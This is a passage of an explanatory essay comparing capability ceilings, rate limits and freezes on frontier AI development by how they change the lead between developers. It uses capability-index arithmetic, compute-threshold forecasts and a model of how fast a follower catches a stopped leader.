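# How AI capability ceilings and rate limits affect the gap between leading and trailing developers

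## Capability ceilings, rate limits and ways of measuring a lead

A limit on AI development can be a capability ceiling, which sets a level no developer may exceed, or a rate limit, which sets a maximum speed of progress. Both slow the strongest systems, but competitors can catch up if the leading company has to stop at a ceiling, while the leader stays ahead if everyone has to slow to the same speed.

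The subject drew wide attention in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter and found that "pace" could cover many policies. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more narrowly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. This definition leaves open whether a rule should limit the level of capability or the speed of progress, and whom it should cover. Few authors compare the two designs directly, and most of what can be said about their effect on leads has to be inferred from proposals with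 other aims.

### Four kinds of limit

A capability ceiling is a fixed level of AI capability, or of some stand-in for it, that no covered developer may exceed. The usual stand-in is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce a model. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, gives the example of a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

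A uniform rate limit is a maximum speed of advance for every developer. A frontier-only rate limit applies only to the leading developers, so trailing ones may move faster. A freeze in place stops every developer at the level it has reached, which amounts to a uniform rate limit of zero. One option from the AI Futures Project comes close to a freeze by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. It would not stop all progress, since engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run and companies might stockpile training data for later.

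In public debate, people use "pause" for both a freeze and a ceiling. A mutual freeze keeps trailing developers where they are, while a common ceiling stops only developers that have reached it and lets the rest catch up. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for six months in which nobody would create a model more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4. Taken literally, the wording suggests a ceiling at GPT-4's level, because a developer with a weaker model could have kept training until it matched GPT-4.

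Ceilings can also rise over time. In an older post, *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, prefers a gradually rising ceiling on training compute to one that ends after a while. felipecalerof likewise favours caps that rise at an adjustable rate. A rising ceiling acts as a rate limit on a leader that has reached it. A follower below the ceiling can still advance at its own speed until it reaches the ceiling too, so the rule affects the gap like a rate limit that applies only to developers at the frontier, including any that catch up.

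The AI Futures Project offers a similar choice between two limits on the models that companies use to automate their own research. One bars models above a fixed capability level. The other, which the project prefers, allows only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Under the fixed level, every company's research tools would probably converge. Under the nine-month rule, the permitted tools improve as the company's own models improve, so a developer with better models today would have better research tools next year, unless its rivals can rent the same older models.

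A rate limit could also be at or above today's pace. The Institute for Progress expects that a paced form of automated research might still bring much faster improvement than present research does. Such a limit would slow developers only if automation greatly sped up progress.

### An index of capability

Measuring the gap between developers requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It resembles the statistics examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

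Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should therefore score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. The method uses only benchmark results and requires no assumptions about compute or release dates. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and the scale has no maximum.

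A five-point gap on this scale can mean a large or small difference in test scores, depending on the test's slope. For models at 160 and 155 and a test of difficulty 157.5, the formula gives expected scores of about 63% and 37% if the slope is 0.21, Epoch AI's value for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. If the slope is 0.08, its value for the WeirdML benchmark, the expected scores are 55% and 45%. According to Epoch AI, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" reported by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

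The AI Futures Project suggests the ECI as a possible measure for regulators, ideally with some private tests added to make gaming harder. Gaming is a reasonable worry because developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and proprietary models may be larger than the index indicates. A model's score can also shift slightly as new results arrive, even if nobody has retested the model, which makes the index awkward to use for a legal threshold.

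### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the leader is at 160 points, the follower is at 155, and each gains 15 points a year. The capability gap is the difference in their levels at one date, here 5 points. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, here 5/15 of a year, or four months.

With a ceiling at 165, the leader reaches it after four months and has to stop, and the follower catches up after eight. The gap stays at 5 points for the first four months, then shrinks steadily to zero over the next four.

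If a uniform limit of 5 points a year replaces the ceiling, the gap stays at 5 points for as long as the limit lasts. But the calendar lag grows from four months to twelve over the first year, because the follower now needs a year to gain the 5 points that the leader gained in four months before the limit.

If the limit of 5 points a year binds only the leader, the follower gains on it by 10 points a year and draws level after six months, at 162.5. The follower can then overtake the leader if the rule applies only to named companies or to one country, but if the rule applies to any developer at the frontier, it then limits both developers.

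| Rule | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 175 | 170 | 5 | 4 months |
| Ceiling at 165 | 165 | 165 | none | none |
| Uniform limit, 5 points a year | 165 | 160 | 5 | 12 months |
| Limit of 5 points a year on the original leader only | 165 | 170 | 5, reversed | 4 months, reversed |
| Limit of 5 points a year on whoever is at the frontier | 165 | 165 | none | none |
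| Freeze in place | 160 | 155 | 5 | 16 months |

Every limit in the table except the freeze leaves the original leader at 165 after a year. The follower is at 160, 165 or 170, depending on the design.

The lag grows by a month with every month of the freeze, but this gives the leader no usable advantage. When the freeze ends and both developers return to 15 points a year, the follower reaches 160 in four months and is again four months behind from then on. A better measure of how much time the leader has to spare is the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped today. The catch-up time is four months if the follower gains 15 points a year and twelve months if it gains 5.

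### The unit of the limit

"Equal" limits on two developers can mean different things. For example, suppose the leader's largest training run used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower's used 1 × 10²⁶. These figures are realistic, since the largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

If each developer may increase its largest run by 50% a year, then after one year the runs are 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶. The ratio is still 4 to 1, but the difference has widened from 3 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶. If each may instead add 1 × 10²⁶ a year, the runs after one year are 5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶. The difference is unchanged, but the ratio has fallen to 2.5 to 1, and after three years it is 7 to 4.

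A third measure, the calendar lag, changes with the growth rate even when the ratio between developers stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that frontier language models' training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 4-to-1 ratio amounts to a lag of roughly ten months, but if compute grew 50% a year, the same ratio would amount to a lag of almost three and a half years.

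Which rule is neutral depends on how compute turns into capability. If each doubling of compute added the same number of index points, the percentage rule would preserve the gap in points, and the equal yearly increment would shrink it. Whether the gap stays constant also depends on whether it is measured in index points or in hours of time horizon. If 5 index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a leader whose models can manage 16-hour tasks is 5 points ahead of a follower at 8 hours. If both advance by 5 points, they reach 32 and 16 hours, so the gap is still 5 points but has grown from 8 hours to 16.

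A more basic objection is that index points may not represent equal amounts of progress. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. If so, a limit of 5 points a year might allow a different amount of real progress at 160 than at 110. Stretching the scale does not affect calendar lag, because the leader still passed each level on the same date. Developers at the same point on the scale also remain equal. A uniform rate limit, however, preserves the gap only in the unit regulators use to set the limit.

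Percentage limits and absolute limits also affect a lead differently when the rule covers a company's whole stock of chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on openly published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that of SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, at 0.62 million. Five per cent of each is about 87,000 and 31,000, so OpenAI would keep its advantage of 2.8 to 1. An absolute cap on research compute, which felipecalerof recommends, would erase that advantage if regulators set it at SpaceXAI's 31,000.

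### When a limit preserves a gap, and what it leaves out

In the worked example, the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader. Real followers make some of their progress through diffusion, by using the leader's published, copied or stolen knowledge. The AI Futures Project describes Chinese companies as relying on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, and on algorithms that American researchers discovered. It also expects theft of algorithms and finished models. Followers can also gain knowledge legally from published papers and open-weight releases. The Institute for Progress proposes extending the American lead by countering distillation and the theft of model weights, and by tightening export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them.

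Diffusion makes the catch-up time longer than the calendar lag, because a leader that stops advancing also stops supplying its followers with anything new. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lag is six months, this implies that the follower would advance at about half its former speed. In the example above, a follower slowed from 15 to 7.5 points a year would need two years, instead of six months, to catch up with a leader advancing at 5. This calculation is an inference from a rough estimate, and it applies the slowdown that the group expects from a complete halt to a case where the leader is still advancing. It shows that the result depends heavily on how independent the follower is of the leader, which a formal model of catch-up has to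 make explicit.

A rate limit holds a gap constant only if it applies to the follower and is no higher than the follower's speed without it. Suppose that, without a limit, the leader would advance 15 points a year and the follower 8. A uniform limit of 10 points a year would slow the leader but not the follower, so the gap would grow by 2 points a year instead of 7. Only a limit of 8 or less would hold the gap constant.

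A follower may also be outside the law's reach. The US Treasury objected to a slowdown for this reason in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." AI Impacts points out that any regulation short of global coverage favours the developers outside it, and that strict American rules might drive leading companies abroad or make them irrelevant. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls it "burning a lead" when a developer slows down alone while it is still ahead. The time available is then no more than the length of the lead. The AI Futures Project accepts that a purely American slowdown would use up some of the lead, because the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also notes that American companies cannot yet keep their models safe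 from foreign intelligence services, so racing ahead may soon give rivals the same capabilities.

A leader that stops may not lose its lead for good, although the example implies that it does. AI Impacts describes two simple models. In the first, progress resumes at its old speed after a pause, and the lost time is never recovered. In the second, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause as chips and methods improve, and the developer jumps up to it when the pause ends. If the leader stops at 160 for four months while the follower catches up, the two restart level in the first model, but in the second the leader jumps to 165 and regains its lead. According to the post, the truth is somewhere in between.

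A ceiling on compute does not remove differences in algorithms. If two developers both train with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but one has methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its model will be as good as the other could make with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As felipecalerof points out, a cap on training runs does not directly control the speed of algorithmic progress. By his figures, final training runs take only about a tenth of a company's research compute, and the rest remains free for experiments. AI Impacts doubts that companies would respond to a cap by finding better algorithms faster, since staff and money do not shift so easily from larger training runs to algorithm research. But even if the pace of discovery does not change, capability keeps rising under a fixed compute ceiling, and a leader with the better research group could stay ahead indefinitely if its methods did not leak.

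Developers with equally good models can still differ in their chips, the number of copies they can run, and their customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* treats AI systems as a workforce that grows with the supply of chips. If OpenAI and SpaceXAI had run equally good and efficient models on the same share of their chips, OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would have supported nearly three times as many copies as SpaceXAI's. These estimates are uncertain because developers rarely disclose their chips, so the figures often rest on power capacity and spending, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. OpenAI also served about a billion users, and a ceiling on the best model's capability would not take away those users or the revenue that pays for more chips.

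Rivals can therefore rank differently on model quality than on resources. Anthropic argues in a paper that democracies should stay ahead of China. It claims that they have a substantial lead in compute and treats their position on "model intelligence" as a separate matter. Anthropic has an interest in the policy it recommends, but the distinction is valid whether or not the policy is right.

### Who reaches the limit, how stable it is and who would accept it

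Capability ceilings and rate limits differ in who ends up at the limit, how stable the result is, and who would agree to it.

According to AI Impacts, a cap on training compute can use up the leading laboratories' lead time and increase "multipolarity", the number of developers close to the frontier. This effect grows over time. felipecalerof argues that as hardware and algorithms improve, a fixed ceiling becomes cheaper to reach, and more actors can reach it. A uniform rate limit keeps the leader alone at the top, but others can still eventually reach any given capability. In the worked example, the follower still reaches 160, after a year instead of four months.

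Stability depends on breakout, a party's secret advance beyond what the agreement allows, and on the response window, the time a compliant party has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Under a common ceiling, a party that cheats is ahead as soon as it exceeds the ceiling. Under a uniform limit of 5 points a year, a follower that secretly returned to 15 would need six months to draw level, while a leader that cheated would add to its existing advantage. Preserving the gap therefore gives the leader more time to respond to cheating and leaves the follower more exposed. Both designs also build up unused potential. felipecalerof expects the temptation to defect to grow with the size of the jump that defection would bring, and the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left idle under an international agreement could fuel very rapid progress once the agreement collapsed.

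To illustrate why rivals might accept limits, Carlsmith imagines a country that puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. With numbers like these, each side can have good reason to hold back as long as the other does, though a government that does not believe in the danger may refuse any deal. Carlsmith places the value of the world in which neither rushes between that of an order favouring one country and that of an order favouring the other. Its place in that range depends partly on the type of limit. A uniform rate limit would bring it closer to what the leader wants, and a common ceiling closer to what the follower wants, so a leader that would agree to a rate limit might well reject a ceiling.

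## How many developers have passed the GPT-4 level since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody imposed one. If the pause had become a lasting limit, OpenAI would at first have been the only developer at that limit. The developers that have matched GPT-4 since then give a rough idea of which others would have reached it.

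The letter also quoted an earlier statement by OpenAI that the most advanced efforts might one day agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute", and replied that the time had come. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested applying the pause to training runs above some compute threshold and described those affected as "a very small pool of actors". It answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short.

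A six-month pause from March to September 2023 would probably have ended with OpenAI still ahead, because GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release, according to Epoch AI. A two-year ceiling would have had a very different result.

### Counting by performance and by compute

Rivals caught up with GPT-4 in early 2024. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) counted four models from four companies that had come out within four weeks and scored close to GPT-4 or above it. His *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* reported that by the end of that year, 18 organisations had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Leads have also become short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the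 top position on the Epoch index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

Counting by training compute gives a smaller group. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, identifies 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table behind the list includes models from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Inflection in the United States, Mistral in France, ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China, and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. But 10²⁵ FLOP is about half of GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. The listed models from Inflection, NVIDIA, Huawei and Aramco fall short of GPT-4's figure, which leaves OpenAI and seven other developers at or above it.

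Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from the big laboratories, models with high benchmark scores and frequently downloaded open models. It estimated each model's compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or from the chips and the training time. For models whose makers disclosed too little, it often estimated compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

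Part of the difference between 18 organisations and eight or twelve comes from better training methods, which let a developer pass GPT-4's performance with less compute. For example, Alibaba used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Qwen-2.5 72B, but when Epoch AI tested its method, the model's scores implied 1.5 × 10²⁵. A compute ceiling at GPT-4's level would have left Alibaba room to train a larger model, but a capability ceiling might already have stopped it.

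### Absolute and relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2028. They assume that the total computing power used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it goes to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divide this training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In those years, about 90% went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest model. They then run a simulation 1,000 times, each time drawing models of each size until the compute runs out.

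They count the results in two ways. An absolute threshold is a fixed number of FLOP. A relative threshold, which they call "frontier-connected", moves with the largest training run so far, for instance by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. These are their median forecasts, with a row for yearly additions obtained by subtracting each year's median total from the next:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
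|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models above 10²⁵ FLOP that year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The totals slightly exaggerate the contrast, because Kumar and Manning count every model to date against the absolute thresholds but only the year's new models against the relative one. Yearly additions are a fairer comparison, and they still more than double while the number of models near the frontier stays level.

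The 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 7 to 35 for that year's models near the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell inside the simulation's interval, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the simulation to data from those years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected a similar pattern, with about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but only 11 near the largest training run in 2030.

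The number of models above an older threshold, 10²³ FLOP, has already grown in the same way. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts two in 2017, 32 by 2022 and at least 127 by 2024. The European Union now has the same difficulty with its AI Act, which presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their makers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass this threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to raising it. The European threshold only triggers duties. If it were a ceiling, the growing count would show how many models were gathering at the limit, though the number of developers would be smaller.

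The count in the last row, which uses a relative threshold, stays flat only if the largest run keeps growing. If a law held the largest run at 10²⁶ FLOP, "within a factor of ten of the largest run" would mean "above 10²⁵ FLOP" every year from then on, and the count near the frontier would start to climb like the counts in the other rows.

A slowly rising ceiling has a milder version of this effect. Kumar and Manning measure concentration as the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run. At a share of 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale; at 5%, at most twenty can. Suppose the share starts at 50% and a law lets the largest run grow by half each year while total training compute quadruples. The share falls to about 19% after one year and 7% after two, leaving room for five developers and then fourteen. A uniform rate limit prevents this only by holding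 each follower's own runs to the same 50% growth.

### Why a fixed level gets cheaper

Reaching a given capability level gets cheaper because computing prices fall and better algorithms need less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports figures for both. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips had doubled about every two years, or grown 1.4 times a year.

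Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. One study of image classifiers found that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 model had fallen by 97.7% by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Another, which ran to 2022, found that it halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. For language models, Pilz and colleagues had only scattered evidence, such as a company's 2022 claim to have matched the two-year-old GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. That would mean the price fell about 3.2-fold a year from hardware and algorithms together.

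GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 1.7-fold, the same performance would cost about $7 million after three years, or a little over $2 million if algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year. These results are only illustrative because the rates come from image classifiers, but under either one, a well-funded start-up could afford by 2026 a level of performance that only a few of the richest companies could afford in 2023.

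This calculation applies to a ceiling on capability. Under a ceiling on compute, better algorithms would improve the model without making the permitted training run cheaper, since the run would still take the same number of operations. Only cheaper hardware would lower the price, and only to about $35 million after three years. Newcomers would therefore reach a compute ceiling more slowly than a capability ceiling, but they would have better models than the first developer had when it got there.

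Small developers may not get the full benefit of these averages, because leading companies have become secretive and some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. However, followers can distil a stronger model, or download an open-weight one and skip most of the expense, and no estimate of training costs includes these shortcuts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, has been available to download since 2024. Many more organisations can therefore run a GPT-4-level model on their own machines than can train one, and as Pilz and colleagues point out, a developer cannot take back weights it has released.

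### When cheaper computing closes a gap

Falling costs do not by themselves bring followers closer to the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys more performance, which benefits the richest developers too. In their example, a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. The large company reaches a new capability first, followed by the medium-sized company and then the individual, but by then the large company has more advanced capabilities. In practice, leading companies have also raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap.

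A limit on performance changes this. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now barely improves accuracy. Near such a limit, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues had in mind limits set by the task itself, but a legal ceiling should affect leads the same way as long as developers obey it. Developers would have more incentive to exceed a legal ceiling, however, because doing so would give them a real advantage, whereas nobody profits from reading digits still more accurately. Pilz and colleagues add that early leaders may keep their customers after losing their technical lead, for instance by building the model into products people already use.

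Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make the condition for catching up precise. They compare a frontier developer, which spends more on training every year, with one on a small fixed budget. Each starts with C₀ of "effective compute", which counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra computing power. Better chips and algorithms multiply the low spender's effective compute by a factor a each year. The frontier developer benefits from the same improvements and adds its growing budget, so its factor b is larger. If P(C) is the performance that a developer gets from effective compute C, the gap after t years is

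P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

Fogelson and colleagues call a performance measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper bound, such as a score out of 100 on a fixed test, is meek because both developers eventually get close to the bound. A measure without an upper bound is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. If performance grows with the logarithm of compute, the gap is t × log(b/a), which widens every year.

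The same ability can look weak or strong depending on how it is measured. Chess programs keep getting stronger with more computing, but any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so only someone who wants to beat other programs still needs the best one. Similarly, the success rate of AI models on one-hour tasks can't go above 100%, but the length of task they can manage has no obvious maximum. The Epoch index is also unbounded, since the research behind it found that its scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. A developer on a fixed budget should therefore fall further behind on the index, even as it catches up on one test after another.

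A legal ceiling on capability effectively gives every performance measure an upper bound. Because no developer may exceed it, a low spender catches up even on measures that would otherwise favour a big spender. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the effective compute needed to reach the ceiling and never raises its budget. At the two rates of progress used in the GPT-4 calculation, it would reach the ceiling after about 2.6 years or 1.8 years. This is an inference from the theory, which does not include a regulator. It also assumes that the follower continues to benefit from progress in chips and algorithms, although some of that progress would probably stop if the leaders stopped.

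A uniform rate limit on effective compute, like the percentage rule for training runs, would preserve the gap between developers on a measure that follows the logarithm of compute. On a test with a maximum score, the gap would still eventually vanish as both developers approached full marks. A rate limit can therefore preserve the leader's general lead while the trailing developer catches up on particular skills.

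None of this gives a timetable for the unrestricted case. Fogelson and colleagues warn that even on a bounded measure, the gap widens before it narrows, and narrowing may take a long time. They also assume that all developers share improvements in algorithms. If leading companies keep their methods secret, catching up takes longer, but it still happens eventually unless shared progress stops completely.

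### How far behind followers are now

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Since January 2026, open models have lagged by an average of four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which Epoch AI likens to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

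If the leading closed models stopped improving, the open models would have to gain 8 points to catch up. At 15 points a year, roughly the frontier's pace since 2024, this would take a little over six months, longer than the current four-month lag. It would take longer still if open developers slowed down for lack of new models to learn from. The current lag is shorter because the closed models have improved unusually quickly since they passed the open models' present level.

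The comparison covers only released models, so a company using a stronger model internally may be further ahead than it appears. It compares developers rather than countries, but the result is close to the four-to-eight-month lead that the AI Futures Project gives the United States over China. For proliferation policy, the open-weight lag is arguably the more important number, because it measures how long a capability stays with companies that can still withdraw it.

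### What the height of a ceiling decides

Some capabilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. A model that does this reliably is dangerous whether or not a better one exists, and a lead over other developers doesn't help much once their models have all crossed the threshold.

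A ceiling below that threshold keeps the capability from every developer that obeys it, including the leader. If the ceiling is above the threshold, the leader acquires the capability and then has to stop, while followers continue until they have it too. A uniform rate limit delays every developer but does not rule the capability out. If the leader uses the delay to prepare defences, a rate limit may be better than a ceiling in the wrong place. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster and no defence is possible, only a ceiling below the threshold helps.

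Pilz and colleagues discuss how a leader, while it stays ahead, can use its better model to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. At a common ceiling the leader loses that advantage, though it can still run more copies of its model, or faster ones, if it has more chips. Such defences may work in cybersecurity but may fail in biology, where even a superior model might not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design.

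Proposed ceilings on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them set a strict maximum, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, only two models pass 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, but 27 do by the end of 2028. On that forecast, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would constrain almost no developers at first, but many models would reach it within a few years.

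At least a dozen developers have already exceeded the two lower ceilings. For them, either ceiling would act more like a freeze. They could train nothing larger, but they would stay ahead of developers below the ceiling as long as they could keep their existing models. If they had to give those models up, they would lose most of their lead. So a low ceiling doesn't equalize today's leaders the way a ceiling just above them would.

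A compute ceiling that at first prevents a dangerous capability can also come to allow it as algorithms improve. Suppose the capability takes ten times the permitted compute with today's methods. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, a permitted run will be enough after two and a half years. At 1.7-fold a year, it will take a little over four. By then many developers may have reached the ceiling, and all those with up-to-date methods would gain the capability at about the same time. Under a uniform rate limit they would gain it one after another, which leaves time to learn from the first case. At least one draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well as training runs, to keep better algorithms from making the ceiling ineffective.

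### Whether a moving frontier can stand in for a stopped one

Every developer that has passed GPT-4 did so while the frontier was moving, so the record could be a poor guide to what would happen under a real ceiling. A company that reached GPT-4's level in late 2024 could learn from models well beyond it, distil them or build on open weights. With a ceiling at that level, those more capable models would not have existed. A ceiling would probably also have made it harder to raise money. xAI was trying to reach the frontier with Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. Investors would hardly have paid for that much computing if the law had allowed only another GPT-4.

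This objection is largely correct about the later arrivals but weaker for the first few. For about a year after March 2023, no released model beat GPT-4 on the Epoch index, so the level followers had to reach barely changed. Because OpenAI was secretive, they also had no published recipe. Willison wrote in December 2023 that people outside OpenAI did not yet know how to build such a model, and within about three months several companies had built one or come close. They knew it was possible, could test GPT-4 as customers and could hire people who had worked at OpenAI, but they would have had the same advantages under a ceiling.

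Even this one-year figure is imperfect, because OpenAI was still working on better models and its rivals were spending heavily in the hope of overtaking it. Under a ceiling, the rivals might have spent less, but they might also have found it easier to buy chips and hire researchers, because OpenAI would have had less use for both. It isn't obvious which effect would have been larger. A year is therefore a reasonable guess for how long the strongest followers would have needed to reach GPT-4 if a ceiling had stopped OpenAI there. It is a poor guide to most of the other organisations on Willison's list of 18, because they had the help of models that the ceiling would have prevented.

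## A model of a follower catching a stopped or slowed leader

How long a follower needs to catch a stopped leader depends on how much of the follower's progress is its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) expresses this in one equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI, but the equation could equally describe two companies.

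The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a to its capability each month, whatever the leader does. Diffusion adds a share δ of the capability gap G, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The follower's speed is the sum:

a + δG

When the two developers are level, diffusion stops and only the term a is left. Diffusion runs only from the original leader to the follower, so a leader that falls behind learns nothing from the developer that passed it.

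Suppose, in a made-up example, that the follower is 10 index points behind the leader, its own research adds 0.25 points a month, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. Diffusion then adds 1 point a month, so the follower gains 1.25 points a month in total. If the leader also gains 1.25 points a month, the gap stays at 10 points, and the calendar lag (Gan's term is "raw lead") is 10/1.25 = 8 months.

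### When the leader stops

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

This is easier to solve for G + a/δ than for G alone, because that sum shrinks at a constant percentage rate, as a radioactive sample does. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months

G(t) + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt).

The follower catches up when G(t) is zero. Only a/δ is then left on the left-hand side, and rearranging gives e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. The catch-up time is therefore

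T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example, u is 4, so the catch-up time is ln(5)/0.10, or 16.1 months, which is twice the calendar lag.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
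| 16.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The follower closes the first half of the gap in about five months and the second half in eleven. Near the end, it has almost nothing left to copy and must close the rest of the gap through its own research, at a fifth of its original speed.

The lag before the halt was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives a ratio that depends only on u:

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

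Without diffusion, the ratio is 1 and the follower's catch-up time equals its lag. It is about 1.4 if diffusion contributes as much as the follower's own research, 2 if diffusion contributes four times as much, and 3 if it contributes sixteen times as much.

Gan models a halt, but the same calculation should apply to a common ceiling. If the ceiling is 10 points above the leader's present level, the leader reaches it in 8 months and the follower reaches it 16 months after the leader. A follower whose progress didn't depend on the leader would reach it only 8 months after the leader. The ceiling eventually closes the gap in both cases. The dependent follower takes longer to catch up, but it is less than 2.5 points behind for the last seven months.

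### When the leader slows down

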